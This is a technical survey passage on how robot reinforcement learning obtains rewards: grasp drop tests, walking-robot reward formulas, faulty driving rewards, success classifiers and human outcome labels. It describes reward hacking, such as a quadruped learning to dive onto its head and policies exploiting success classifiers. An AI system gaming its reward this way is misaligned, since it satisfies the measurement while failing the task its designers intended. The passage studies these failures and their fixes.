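Julian and colleagues chose 500,000 gradient steps for every policy in the table, based on this curve and several other experiments. They acknowledge that this number was not the best for every policy, and they think this explains why the results with 200 grasps or fewer vary so much. They suggest alternating between training on stored grasps and testing on the robot.

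Such tests can need more than half as many rewards as the training. Testing the policy at five points with 50 grasps each takes 250 scored grasps, compared with 400 in the training set. With an automatic check, this takes about two and a half hours of robot time. If a person has to judge the grasps, they have to come back after the training has started.

The whole study took more than 15,000 grasps and 14 days of robot time, spread over about a month. The training sets for the six scenes account for only 4,800 of these, and most of the other grasps presumably went into testing.

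### Whether the drop test still works after the change

A change that makes the policy perform worse could also make the check that provides its rewards less accurate. Julian and colleagues don't describe how they labelled grasps in the changed scenes. If they kept the drop test, it should have worked despite most of the changes, because it compares two pictures of the same bin taken moments apart. A checkerboard or the light from a lamp that stays on appears in both pictures and cancels out. The gripper is out of view in both, so its shape doesn't matter.

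Transparent bottles are harder to detect because the floor of the bin shows through them. A falling bottle therefore changes fewer pixels, and the difference may stay below the threshold. Strong glare can also hide an object if that part of the picture is already as bright as the camera can record. In either case, the algorithm would train on successes marked as failures. If the same test also scored the final policies, the 66% for bottles would be too low.

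Moving lights would cause the opposite error. Under the disco lights that Hansen and colleagues used, the two pictures could differ even when nothing had fallen, so the test would record an empty gripper as a success. Because each step subtracts 0.05 from the reward, the policy would earn the most by holding the empty gripper above the required height and ending the episode as soon as possible, and its recorded success rate would be close to 100%.

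Measuring the distance between the gripper's fingers as a second check would catch many of these errors, because it doesn't depend on the light and a bottle holds the fingers well apart. The robot would still need the camera for thin objects. A person could also watch 50 grasps in the new scene and compare the outcomes with the test's records. At ten seconds each, that takes less than ten minutes, whereas judging all 800 training grasps would take over two hours.

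### Where a check like this exists

Robots in Amazon's warehouses do a task much like the one in the laboratory. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes robot arms that lift packages from a pile with suction cups and place them on small mobile robots. The system logs whether each pick succeeded. A model trained on about 395,000 of these picks predicts the chance of success for every possible pick in a new pile, and the arm starts with the picks that have the highest predicted chance. This is simpler than full reinforcement learning, but if each pick counts as a one-step episode, the prediction serves as a Q estimate with no later rewards to include.

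In a fleet-wide test with more than a million picks per method, the learned model succeeded on 93.7% of picks and the best hand-written ranking rules on 92.3%, so the model had about 19% fewer failures. Later the same year, *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reported that the fleet handled up to six million packages a day.

At that volume, the main burden is the attempts themselves, because a robot has to try some picks that may fail in order to learn which ones work. In the fleet test, arms following hand-written rules failed about 20,000 more times in 1.16 million picks when they chose random points on the packages than when they aimed near the centre. Such failures matter more in a warehouse than in a laboratory, because they can mean dropped packages or delays. But a model trained on some of the random picks was better at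 predicting the outcome of other off-centre picks, which an arm needs when it can't reach the centre of a package.

Both tasks end quickly and have a yes-or-no result with a physical sign, either an object falling into a bin or a package arriving on a mobile robot. Some other industrial jobs are similar. An electric screwdriver can measure how tightly it has driven a screw, and a tester can check whether current flows through a plug a robot has just inserted.

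A glued joint is harder to check than a grasp. Its strength is unknown until the glue has set, and loading it until it fails destroys it. Many household tasks lack a simple check too. A robot can't find out whether a shirt is neatly folded by dropping it. A meal takes an hour to cook, its quality is a matter of degree, and a failed attempt uses up the ingredients. Tidying a room is slow to practise even where the robot can judge the result with a camera, because someone has to make the room untidy again before the next attempt.

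A separate check for each task also becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. *MT-Opt* (2021), a system that trains one policy for many tasks, uses a neural network to judge from the final image whether each attempt succeeded. People provide examples of success for every task, and they may have to add more when the robot reaches situations that the network misjudges. Some robot fleets in 2026 also depend on people to label results.

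## Hand-written reward functions for walking robots and self-driving cars

A hand-written reward function is a formula that turns measurements into a score. Engineers choose the measurements and how much each one counts. A formula can score a robot many times a second, while the drop test gives one yes-or-no result per grasp. For walking robots, these formulas have worked even outdoors, because the robot's own sensors measure most of what matters. Many published formulas for self-driving cars contain serious faults, and some of what matters in driving is hard to measure.

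### A four-legged robot on a lawn

In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the walking policies of a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. They had trained the policies in simulation, on flat ground, to imitate reference movements. One was a recording of a dog pacing, a gait in which both legs on one side swing forward together. Another was a sidestep made by an animator. The reward at each step measured how closely the robot matched the reference:

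r = 0.5A + 0.05S + 0.2F + 0.15B + 0.1V

Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the robot departs from the reference.

| Term | Weight | What it compares with the reference | Where the measurement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | Joint angles | Sensors in the joints |
| S | 0.05 | Joint speeds | Sensors in the joints |
| F | 0.20 | Positions of the feet | Calculation from the joint angles |
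| B | 0.15 | Position and orientation of the body | Motion sensor for orientation, estimator for position |
| V | 0.10 | Speed and turning rate of the body | Estimator for speed, motion sensor for turning |

The formula for the joint angles is

A = exp[−5 Σ(q̂ⱼ − qⱼ)²]

where q̂ⱼ is the reference angle of joint j, qⱼ is the robot's own angle, and Σ adds up the squared differences over all the joints. If every joint is off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), A is 0.55. If every joint is off by twice as much, A is only 0.09.

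Three quarters of the reward's weight depends only on the joint sensors, which work the same way on grass as in a laboratory. The body's speed is harder to obtain because the robot has no sensor for it. The estimator adds up the motion sensor's acceleration measurements to get a speed, but small errors accumulate, so it corrects the result using the legs. Whenever a foot touches the ground, the estimator assumes that the foot is still and calculates the body's speed from the joint speeds.

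Smith and colleagues checked the estimator indoors against motion capture, which tracks a moving body with cameras around a room. The estimates of orientation and turning rate were very accurate, and the estimate of speed was reasonably accurate. The estimated position drifted over several episodes but was good enough within one.

On a slippery lawn, a foot may slide backwards while touching the ground. The calculation then adds forward motion that did not happen, so a robot could in principle earn a high reward by sliding its feet without going anywhere. The fine-tuned robot did move across the lawn, so the estimate was evidently good enough there.

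### What two hours of fine-tuning achieved

Before fine-tuning, the robot made very little progress pacing forward on the lawn and tended to trip and fall pacing backward. After less than two hours of operation, it paced steadily in both directions with very few failures. Indoors, Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the sidestep separately on carpet, on a doormat with crevices and on memory foam. The original policy twitched violently and fell on all three. The robot learned to complete the sidestep without stumbling in less than 2.5 hours per surface, including battery changes and repairs.

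Nobody had to score the robot's behavior during those hours, and a person could not have kept up with its 33 actions a second. A separate recovery policy put the robot back on its feet after every fall and never failed. On the lawn, the robot paced forward or backward, whichever would bring it closer to its starting point. A person still had to carry it back when it left the training area, but much less often than a single gait would have required.

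In simulation, Smith and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two methods that prepare a policy to adapt before deployment. One infers the current conditions from the robot's recent movements and uses no reward after deployment. The other uses rewards to search among behaviours the policy learned in training. Both did well on ground similar to that in training, but much worse on rugged ground and on a surface as slippery as ice. Fine-tuning also started badly on these surfaces but kept improving until the robot could walk. A reward is most useful when the new environment requires a behaviour the policy has never learned.

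### A simpler formula and a robot that dived onto its head

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained the same type of robot from random initial weights on the real ground. This was not fine-tuning, but it tested whether a much simpler reward would work outdoors:

r = rᵥ − 0.1ω²

The speed term rᵥ is 1 when the robot walks forward at one to two times a target speed, and less outside that range. Standing still earns 0.5, and walking backward at the target speed earns 0. The second term penalises turning, using the turning rate ω (omega) that the motion sensor measures.

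In the first indoor experiments, a virtual-reality tracking system measured the robot's forward speed. The system was impractical outdoors, so the researchers switched to an onboard estimator like the one used on the lawn. The estimator was much less accurate and consistently underestimated the speed. The robot still learned to walk in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces, including a lawn, a hiking trail and a layer of bark about 30 centimetres deep.

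An estimator that always reads low does limited harm with this formula. If it reports 80% of the true speed, the robot has to walk 25% faster than the target to get the full reward, but walking faster still earns more than standing still. Errors that change which behaviour scores best are more dangerous.

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine ran into this kind of error in early experiments. Their reward used the robot's speed in the direction its nose was pointing. When the robot tipped over, its nose pointed at the ground, so falling counted as moving forward, and the robot learned to dive onto its head.

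This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The speed measurement was correct and the algorithm worked correctly, but the formula did not describe walking. The researchers fixed it by counting only motion parallel to the ground. The fix was short, but somebody had to watch the robot fall and work out why falling increased the reward, because a log of the rewards alone would have looked like progress.

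### Faster learning and heavier equipment since 2025

Training times have continued to fall. Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, taught a four-legged robot to walk in any direction with eight minutes of training on the robot itself, and demonstrated it indoors and outdoors.

Humanoid robots have further to fall and are harder to train safely. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a humanoid learned to match the speed of a treadmill while hanging from a robot arm. The arm had to follow the humanoid's movements, because a stationary arm often dragged it backward and interfered with learning. Fine-tuning the whole policy improved the walking at first, but then performance collapsed. The researchers instead adjusted a small set of numbers that the policy receives as input. The treadmill makes speed easy to control, but few places where a humanoid might work have a treadmill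 and a supporting arm.

*Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) describes a Booster T1 humanoid whose policy worked in two simulators but failed on the real robot. Fine-tuning improved the policy substantially with only several minutes of real movement, but the process took several hours and many battery changes because the robot moved for at most eight seconds at a time and then waited for the computer to update its models. The method also needs an estimate of the height of the robot's body, which someone has to find a way to measure.

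### Eight checks on rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from 19 publications on self-driving cars. They studied ten of these in detail, often by writing to the researchers, and applied eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks in the table is faulty, and failing any of the others is a reason to look more closely.

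| Check | What a failure looks like | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The formula rewards a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 publications, for example through a penalty for changing lanes |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 formulas scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The formula accepts more crashes than people would | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would cause |
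| Loopholes | The policy learns bad behaviour that raises its score | No catastrophic case, but one racing car stayed in the middle of the track when that was slower |
| Missing attributes | The formula leaves out something that matters | A formula that ignores passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | The formula counts the same harm twice | Separate penalties for a collision and for the repairs |
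| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the policy behaves well | All 8 teams that described their design process |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits details needed to judge the reward | 9 of 10 publications |

Shaping can be unsafe. For example, staying in one lane is usually a sign of calm driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to avoid a pedestrian. Bonuses that cancel out along the way, like those in Murphy's example, avoid this problem. None of the eight closely studied publications that used shaping separated the shaping terms from the real objective or showed that those terms were safe.

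Designing a reward function by trial and error can remove some faults but hide others. Designers may notice a policy that drives in circles to collect points for progress. But they tune the formula to one learning algorithm, one training period and one set of roads, and nobody knows how it will perform under other conditions. This is a particular concern for fine-tuning, which applies the formula to new roads.

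### How a crash can score higher than staying parked

The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It subtracts points for collision damage and for driving on the pavement or in the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues calculated the score of a car that drives 500 metres of a one-kilometre trip, reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane and is completely wrecked:

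500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

The wrecked car scores about 501 points more than a parked car, which scores 0. The damage itself subtracts 0.00002 points, the same amount the car gains by moving forward 0.02 millimetres.

The formula still gives 1,003 points for finishing the trip, so training does discourage crashes, because a crash ends the episode and the car loses the points for the remaining 500 metres. The car would lose nearly as many points if it broke down harmlessly at the same spot.

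The check on risk tolerance also covers formulas that rank the three outcomes correctly. Suppose a finished trip earns +10, a crash costs −50, and staying at home earns 0. (These values are only for illustration.) If a fraction c of trips ends in a crash, the average reward for driving is

10(1 − c) − 50c = 10 − 60c

This is positive when c is below 1/6, so under this formula, a driver gains on average by driving if fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

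One of the two published formulas that passed the preference check allows almost exactly this much risk. Written for crossing an intersection, it gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash scores −10.1, and waiting until time runs out scores −1. Crossing and waiting therefore have the same average score when 16.5% of crossings end in a crash, or about one in six.

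The most cautious of the nine formulas breaks even at about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Their calculations rest on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. One of the nine formulas was for a racing game, where real-world safety does not apply. The others came from research projects, mostly in simulators, so the result doesn't show how dangerous any commercial self-driving car is.

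### Why a larger penalty is not enough

Raising the crash penalty can prevent a new policy from learning to drive. If a finished trip earns +10, the penalty has to be about one million points for a policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips to break even. A new policy that crashes once in a hundred trips would then lose about 10,000 points per trip on average, so it would score best by never leaving the parking space.

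Knox and colleagues answer that training can start from a policy that already drives well, or can begin with a small penalty and raise it gradually. This favors fine-tuning, since a deployed policy is presumably well past the beginner stage. But a good policy hardly ever crashes. If a car crashed once in 100,000 trips, all those trips would produce only one useful crash record, and someone would have to be in the crash, whereas the walking robot could fall many times in an afternoon without serious harm.

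Other parts of driving are hard to score even when there are no crashes. For example, if progress toward the destination is scored as the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi. The value of a partial trip depends on where the passenger ends up and why they were travelling, which is information the car usually doesn't have.

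Late braking may also frighten a passenger even when it is safe. The car can measure how hard it braked but not whether the passenger was afraid. Developers could survey passengers, but passengers would tire of answering after every ride. Breaking the law leads to fines, lost time or even prison, and these have no common unit.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death would take $11.60 off a trip's reward. This makes the weights less arbitrary, but someone still has to estimate the risk on each trip and the value of a comfortable ride.

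*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later survey of the driving literature, found that reward design still received too little attention. It notes that the objectives conflict and that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. A reward formula that works in one city may therefore need new weights in another.

The walking formulas also leave things out, and give the same score whether the robot crosses a bare lawn or a flower bed. This did not matter in the experiments because people chose the training area and kept the robot inside it, but a car shares the road with people who have not agreed to be part of its training.

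### Defining a reward and measuring it

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) describe two separate kinds of work that a hand-written reward requires. Defining the reward means writing a formula, training a policy, discovering unintended behaviour and repairing the formula, often several times. Measuring the reward means obtaining the quantities in the formula from the real world, which can take substantial engineering even when the formula is perfect. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that writing rewards by hand becomes untenable as robots take on more kinds of tasks.

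The diving robot had sound measurements but needed a better definition of its reward. The cube-pushing arm's reward was easy to define, but nothing on the real table measured it.

Earlier robot studies often solved the measurement problem by adding equipment to the laboratory. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives three examples. One study used motion capture to track what the robot was handling. Another attached a sensor to a door to measure how far it had opened. A third used a second robot to pick up balls the first had dropped, so the next attempt could begin.

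Such equipment can provide accurate rewards, but its cost grows with the number of places that need it. A motion-capture system needs cameras mounted around the workspace, markers on whatever it tracks, and calibration to turn camera images into positions. Someone has to repeat this work in every new room and again if a camera moves. A robot that opens doors throughout an office building would need a sensor on each door.

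Walking is unusual because its reward is easy both to write and to measure. One formula works on many surfaces, and the robot carries the sensors it needs. But earlier four-legged robots learned to walk using rewards from motion capture, which confined their training to the laboratory. The onboard estimator made it possible to train on a lawn. Zhu and colleagues consider it exceptionally difficult to get the reward from a robot's own sensors for all but the simplest tasks, because the robot must perceive any object that the reward depends on.

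### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of defining a reward. *Eureka* (2023) presents a system that automates the cycle of writing, testing and repair:

1. A person supplies a description of the task, the program code of the environment and a fitness function, which scores how well a trained policy does the task.
2. A language model writes several candidate reward functions as code.
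3. The system trains a policy with each candidate and scores the result with the fitness function.
4. The language model receives the best candidate and its results, and writes improved versions.
5. The system repeats the cycle and keeps the reward function with the highest score.

The repetition matters because the first attempts may not run or may produce poor policies. Language models have become much better at programming since 2023, so they probably need fewer attempts now. This weakens the objection that reward fine-tuning requires an expert to write a new formula for every task.

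Someone still has to define the fitness function, which is the real objective. The generated code gives the policy more frequent feedback to help it reach that objective. For a walking robot, the fitness function might be the distance covered without a fall. For a car, it would have to weigh crashes against delays and comfort. Designers got this weighting wrong in the published driving rewards.

Testing the candidates is also much faster and safer in a simulator than in the new environment. Five rounds of 16 candidates would take 80 training runs. At 20 minutes per run, that is about 27 hours on a real walking robot, and some of the candidates might teach it to dive onto its head. Engineers can test the candidates in simulation and use only the best formula on the robot, but then they have tested that formula only on simulated measurements.

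Generated code needs those measurements as much as hand-written code does. A formula for the distance from the cube to the disc is no use on the real table without them. A language model could instead write code that detects the cube in the camera image, or that calls another model trained to classify whether the task is done. The reward would then be only as accurate as that detection or classification.

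## Success classifiers built for one task

When roboticists can't measure a result directly, they usually train a success classifier, a model that predicts from camera images whether a robot has completed one specific task. They don't have to write a formula or attach a sensor to the object, but they do need to collect example images of success and failure.

HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms directly on real hardware, gets nearly all its rewards from such classifiers. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it for tasks such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt over two pulleys and flipping an object in a pan. They trained a new policy for each task, but a classifier can also supply rewards for fine-tuning an existing policy.

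### Five minutes of examples

The classifier for a task takes five steps:

1. An operator steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held 3D controller, and clicks its button when the arm has succeeded. Images recorded at those moments count as successes and all others as failures. A typical set has 200 successes and 1,000 failures and takes about five minutes to collect.
2. A network already trained on ordinary photographs turns each image into features, and a small new network learns to separate successes from failures.
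3. The researchers run the classifier on images kept out of the training set.
4. If it makes too many mistakes, the operator records more examples of the situations it misjudged, and the researchers retrain it.
5. During reinforcement learning, the classifier judges the camera images as they arrive. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.

Luo and colleagues took step 4 only where necessary, and they don't describe any retraining once a policy had started to learn. The memory-card policy trained on 32,000 steps, almost an hour of movement at ten steps a second, so five minutes of labelling replaced judging continuously for that long.

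The classifiers were right on 95% to 99% of test images, depending on the task. These figures are hard to interpret because Luo and colleagues don't report false positives (failures accepted as successes) separately. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, a classifier that labeled every image a failure would be right 83% of the time. An accuracy of 95% could then mean that the classifier misses 30% of successes and accepts no failures, or that it recognizes every success and accepts 6% of failure images.

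The task of knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip had no classifier, and a person scored every episode instead. Training took 10,000 steps in 20-step episodes, so the person made about 500 judgments.

### The operator's part in training

HIL-SERL also needs a person beside the robot during training. Before training, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task. When the policy gets stuck or heads toward a bad state, the operator takes over with the SpaceMouse, corrects the movement and hands control back. Half of each training batch comes from stored demonstrations and corrections, and the other half comes from the robot's recent experience.

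The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves, until no corrections are needed. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the arm all the way to success, because this makes the policy's Q estimates too high and can make training unstable.

They tested each finished policy 100 times and compared it with imitation learning, which copies a person's movements and uses no reward. For most tasks, both methods had the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections.

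| Task | Classifier accuracy | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 97% | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Car dashboard assembly | 98% | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Handover between two arms | 99% | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Timing belt assembly | 96% | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Object flipping | 97% | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |
| Jenga whipping | Scored by a person | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

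In a comparison on three tasks, policies trained with the classifier's rewards but without demonstrations or corrections never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the policy succeeded in all attempts at flipping, 48% of attempts at inserting the memory card and none at assembling the dashboard. Corrections lead the arm to successes it would hardly ever reach by itself, and the classifier can then reward them.

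Kim, Saha and colleagues describe the same dependence in *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, which reports an informal trial with an inexpensive robot arm. For most of training, their policy earned no reward unless someone intervened. They pressed a key to mark successes instead of using a classifier.

They also tried reward fine-tuning. A policy trained for 16 hours in simulation failed completely on the real arm, and after four more hours of training on the arm it made some successful picks. A new policy with no simulator training worked after about 40 minutes. They concluded that the simulator had helped little, but they had also confined the second policy to a much smaller workspace, which makes learning easier.

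### When half the rewards are wrong

False positives do the most harm when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose 5 of every 100 attempts succeed, and the classifier accepts all 5 but also accepts 5% of the 95 failures, or 4.75 on average. Nearly half of the 9.75 attempts it rewards are then failures.

If p is the policy's true success rate and f is the fraction of failures that the classifier accepts, the share of rewarded attempts that are really failures is

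f(1 − p) / [p + f(1 − p)]

With f fixed at 5%, this share depends only on how good the policy is.

| True success rate | Rewarded attempts that are failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

Classifier errors do the most harm early in training because there are few successes and many failures that the classifier can mistake for successes. HIL-SERL's early corrections help by adding real successes. Fine-tuning also has an advantage because a deployed policy that still works half the time starts near the bottom of the table.

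The 5% in this example applies to whole attempts, but Luo and colleagues report accuracy on single images. A failed attempt of 100 steps gives the classifier 100 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepted 1% of failure images at random, 63% of these attempts would contain at least one false success. The real share would be lower because neighbouring images look alike, so errors cluster. Even so, a classifier with 99% accuracy on images can still be much less accurate on whole attempts.

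The harm also depends on which failures the classifier accepts, and a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar images. If it instead accepted a random 5% of failed attempts, a failing movement would receive an average reward of 0.05 and a successful one would receive 1. Given enough attempts, the Q estimates could still distinguish the two.

Suppose the classifier accepts a memory card that is resting on the slot but hasn't gone in. The policy can then earn the full reward sooner, without inserting the card. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 for this task. If resting the card takes 20 steps and inserting it takes 40, a reward of 1 is worth 0.54 for resting the card and 0.30 for inserting it, so more training would make this failure more common.

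The training images therefore need to include failures that look almost like successes. *banana in pot hilserl*, a model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a classifier that judges whether a banana has been placed in a pot. All 51 recorded demonstrations were successful, so the failure images came from the first 55% of each recording, before the banana reached the pot. The classifier was right on 99.5% of the test images, but none of them showed a failed attempt, so it might count an episode as a success when the gripper opens and the banana lands beside the pot.

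### Policies that exploit the classifier

Even a classifier tested on realistic failures can become less accurate as the policy learns. Training steers the policy toward whatever the classifier scores highly, including situations that nobody thought to photograph. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) calls this form of reward hacking the "classifier exploitation problem".

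The 2019 work proposes asking a person to label a few dozen situations while the policy is training. This is barely 0.1% of the data the robot collects, but the person has to be available when the labels are needed. In HIL-SERL, the five minutes of labelling can all happen before training.

VICE corrects the classifier without human input. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a software package that preceded HIL-SERL. VICE adds every situation the policy visits to the classifier's training set, labels it as a failure, and updates the classifier after each round. A situation that the classifier mistakes for success therefore loses its high score if the policy keeps returning to it.

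Some of the visited situations that VICE labels as failures are real successes. The original success examples stay in the training set, so the classifier should become less certain about real successes without rejecting them. Someone still has to provide those examples, which must resemble success where the robot now works.

### Rewards predicted by a model from the simulator

A reward model trained before deployment may fail for the same reason as the policy. In *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, Wang, Fang and Hager (2024) tested whether such a model can still be useful. They did so because the simulator's rewards depend on internal state that a real camera doesn't provide.

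Predicted reward fine-tuning (PRFT) trains a reward predictor alongside the policy in the simulator. The predictor takes a camera image and an action and outputs an estimated reward, r̂. The simulator supplies the true reward, r, and training reduces the squared error (r̂ − r)².

After deployment, the predictor stays fixed. As the policy acts in the new environment, the predictor estimates the missing reward at each step, and soft actor-critic uses these estimates to continue training the policy. Unlike a success classifier, the predictor can provide a dense reward, and it needs no human labels because the simulator calculated all of its training targets.

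Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the predictor may be able to correct the policy even though both learn from the same simulated images. First, the policy's errors accumulate, because one wrong movement can lead to an unfamiliar situation where the next movement is more likely to be wrong, while the predictor only has to score one step at a time. Second, some errors in the predictor's scores are harmless.

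To examine those errors, they took situations from a simulated walking task and showed each one to the predictor twice, with the original background and with a distracting video behind the walker. The video made the predictions less accurate and generally more cautious. Part of the change resembled

r̂ = kr + b

where k is a positive number and b is a constant. With k = 0.5 and b = 0.1, true rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.2 and 0.5. The gap is smaller, but the better result still scores higher, so the best policy stays the same. This is true if all episodes have the same length. If success ends the episode, a positive b pays the policy a little for every step it delays.

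A yes-or-no classifier tolerates less of this kind of error. The classifiers in *PAKT* (2026), a study of robot assembly, give a reward only when their success score exceeds 0.85. If a new background lowered the score of a real success from 0.95 to 0.60, the policy would receive no reward, even if successes still scored higher than failures.

### What fine-tuning on predicted rewards achieved

Wang and colleagues tested PRFT on six simulated tasks, each with an easy and a hard video background. They started with policies trained on images blended with random photographs to prepare them for visual changes. PRFT had the highest average score in 10 of the 12 tests among the five methods compared, which included the reward-free method PAD.

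The effect varied widely between tasks. The average score rose from 303 to 860 on balancing a pole in front of the hard background, where PAD reached 254. It barely changed on swinging up a pole in front of the easy background, going from 825 to 826, and it fell from 171 to 154 on running in front of the hard background. That drop is small compared with the variation between runs, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the predicted rewards had become too inaccurate to help.

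A second set of tests changed the background, colours and camera position by increasing amounts. The gain was largest under fairly strong changes, where average scores rose by 50% after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and by 70% after 50,000. The gain was smaller under the strongest changes, because the predictions became less accurate while the policy needed more correction.

Wang and colleagues also moved a policy from simulation to a real UR5 robot arm that had to bring its gripper within 5 centimetres of the centre of a red disc. Before fine-tuning, the arm sometimes kept moving toward the same edge of the table wherever the disc was. PRFT raised the success rate from around 50% to around 70%, and PAD did not help. They evaluated each policy on 25 episodes, so the improvement is about five more successes and could be due to chance.

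Fine-tuning on badly wrong predictions can make a policy worse than it was before, and Wang and colleagues had no method for detecting this. Occasional outcome labels could again reveal a large decline. The researchers also assumed in their tests that only the appearance of the environment had changed.

### One classifier per task, and perhaps per site

A classifier trained on images from the new site doesn't have to generalize from another site's images. The operator can collect examples on the new table, under the lighting there, in about the time HIL-SERL requires. If someone later moves the camera or changes the lighting, the classifier may need new examples.

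HIL-SERL provides little evidence about how often this would happen, because Luo and colleagues cropped the images to the relevant area, varied the starting conditions only modestly and did not test the system in unstructured environments. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) makes the related criticism that HIL-SERL and similar systems "do not explicitly consider visual robustness".

Each new task needs its own classifier. The motherboard assembly used separate classifiers for inserting the memory card, fitting a storage drive, plugging in a USB cable and clipping the cable down. *PAKT* also has a separate classifier for each of its four tasks, because success looks so different in each.

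SERL can train a second policy to return the objects to their starting positions, so that nobody has to reset them by hand, but this policy needs its own reward. SERL also allows hand-written rewards where the robot's position is enough to judge success, as when it inserts a circuit board held firmly in its gripper.

Suppose a company has 100 sites with ten tasks each and builds a classifier for each task at each site. At five minutes per classifier, collecting the images takes 83 hours. If an operator also has to supervise each policy for one to two and a half hours, as in most of the HIL-SERL experiments, supervision adds 1,000 to 2,500 hours. Fine-tuning a policy that already works would probably need less supervision, but it would still likely take more time than building the classifier.

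A general model that judges many tasks, such as the one in *RoboReward* (2026), could save the work of building a classifier for each task. A company whose operators already watch its robots could also ask those operators to mark whether each attempt succeeded. The marking takes time for every attempt, but nobody has to retrain a classifier when the lighting changes.

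## Robot fleets whose results are labelled by people

An outcome label records whether an episode succeeded or failed. A person watching a robot can give one in seconds, without a sensor, formula or classifier. In 2025 and 2026, the robot companies Physical Intelligence and AgiBot used outcome labels and up to 96 robots at once to improve vision-language-action models (VLAs) on tasks that last several minutes.

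### Judging less of what an agent does

Reinforcement learning can take millions of steps, far more than people can score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead asked people to compare pairs of short video clips, which covered less than 1% of the agents' experience. A model learned to predict rewards from these comparisons and scored the rest. Simulated robots learned to move from about 700 comparisons, and agents learned to play Atari games from about 5,500.

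With outcome labels, people judge only the result of each episode, so the algorithm has to infer which steps contributed to it. In AgiBot's largest experiment, where robots packed phones into boxes, a typical episode had about 3,500 recorded steps and one label.

### How one label scores thousands of steps

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) of Physical Intelligence describe RECAP, a method for training a VLA on outcome labels. It turns each label into a reward for every step:

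- −1 for each step before the last
- 0 for the last step of a successful episode
- −C for the last step of a failed episode, where C is a large number

A person only decides whether the episode succeeded, which sets the reward for the last step to 0 for success or −C for failure. Every other step gets −1, so the same formula works for folding a shirt and making coffee. In a successful episode, the return from any step onward is minus the number of steps left, so an arm that will finish in 2,000 steps has a return of about −2,000.

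RECAP then trains a value function, a network that predicts this return from the camera images and the written instruction. Once a person has labelled an episode, a program can calculate the return at every step by counting back from the end. The robot receives 50 commands a second, so one label on a successful 100-second episode provides about 5,000 training examples.

After many episodes, the network can estimate from an image how much work remains. A half-folded shirt gets a fairly high value because it has often come shortly before a success, while a shirt on the floor gets a low one because it has often come before a long delay or a failure.

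The change in this estimate shows whether the robot's recent movements helped. RECAP calculates their advantage, which compares what happened with what the value function expected:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(situation after N steps) − V(situation now)

Suppose the value function expects 1,000 more steps, so V is −1,000. After 50 steps it expects only 900 more:

A = −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50

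The arm made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it had dropped the shirt instead and now needed an expected 1,300 steps, the advantage would be

A = −50 − 1,300 + 1,000 = −350

The value function's estimate dropped when the shirt fell because similar situations in earlier episodes had led to slow or failed attempts, so nobody had to mark that moment. In the examples Amin and colleagues show, the value function correctly identifies mistakes during an episode. But if its estimates are wrong, RECAP can credit the wrong movements even when every label is correct.

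### Folding laundry and making espresso

RECAP trains the policy on both good and bad movements. The policy receives the images, the instruction and a short text labelling the recorded movement as high or low advantage, and it learns to reproduce that movement. During testing, the policy always receives the high-advantage text.

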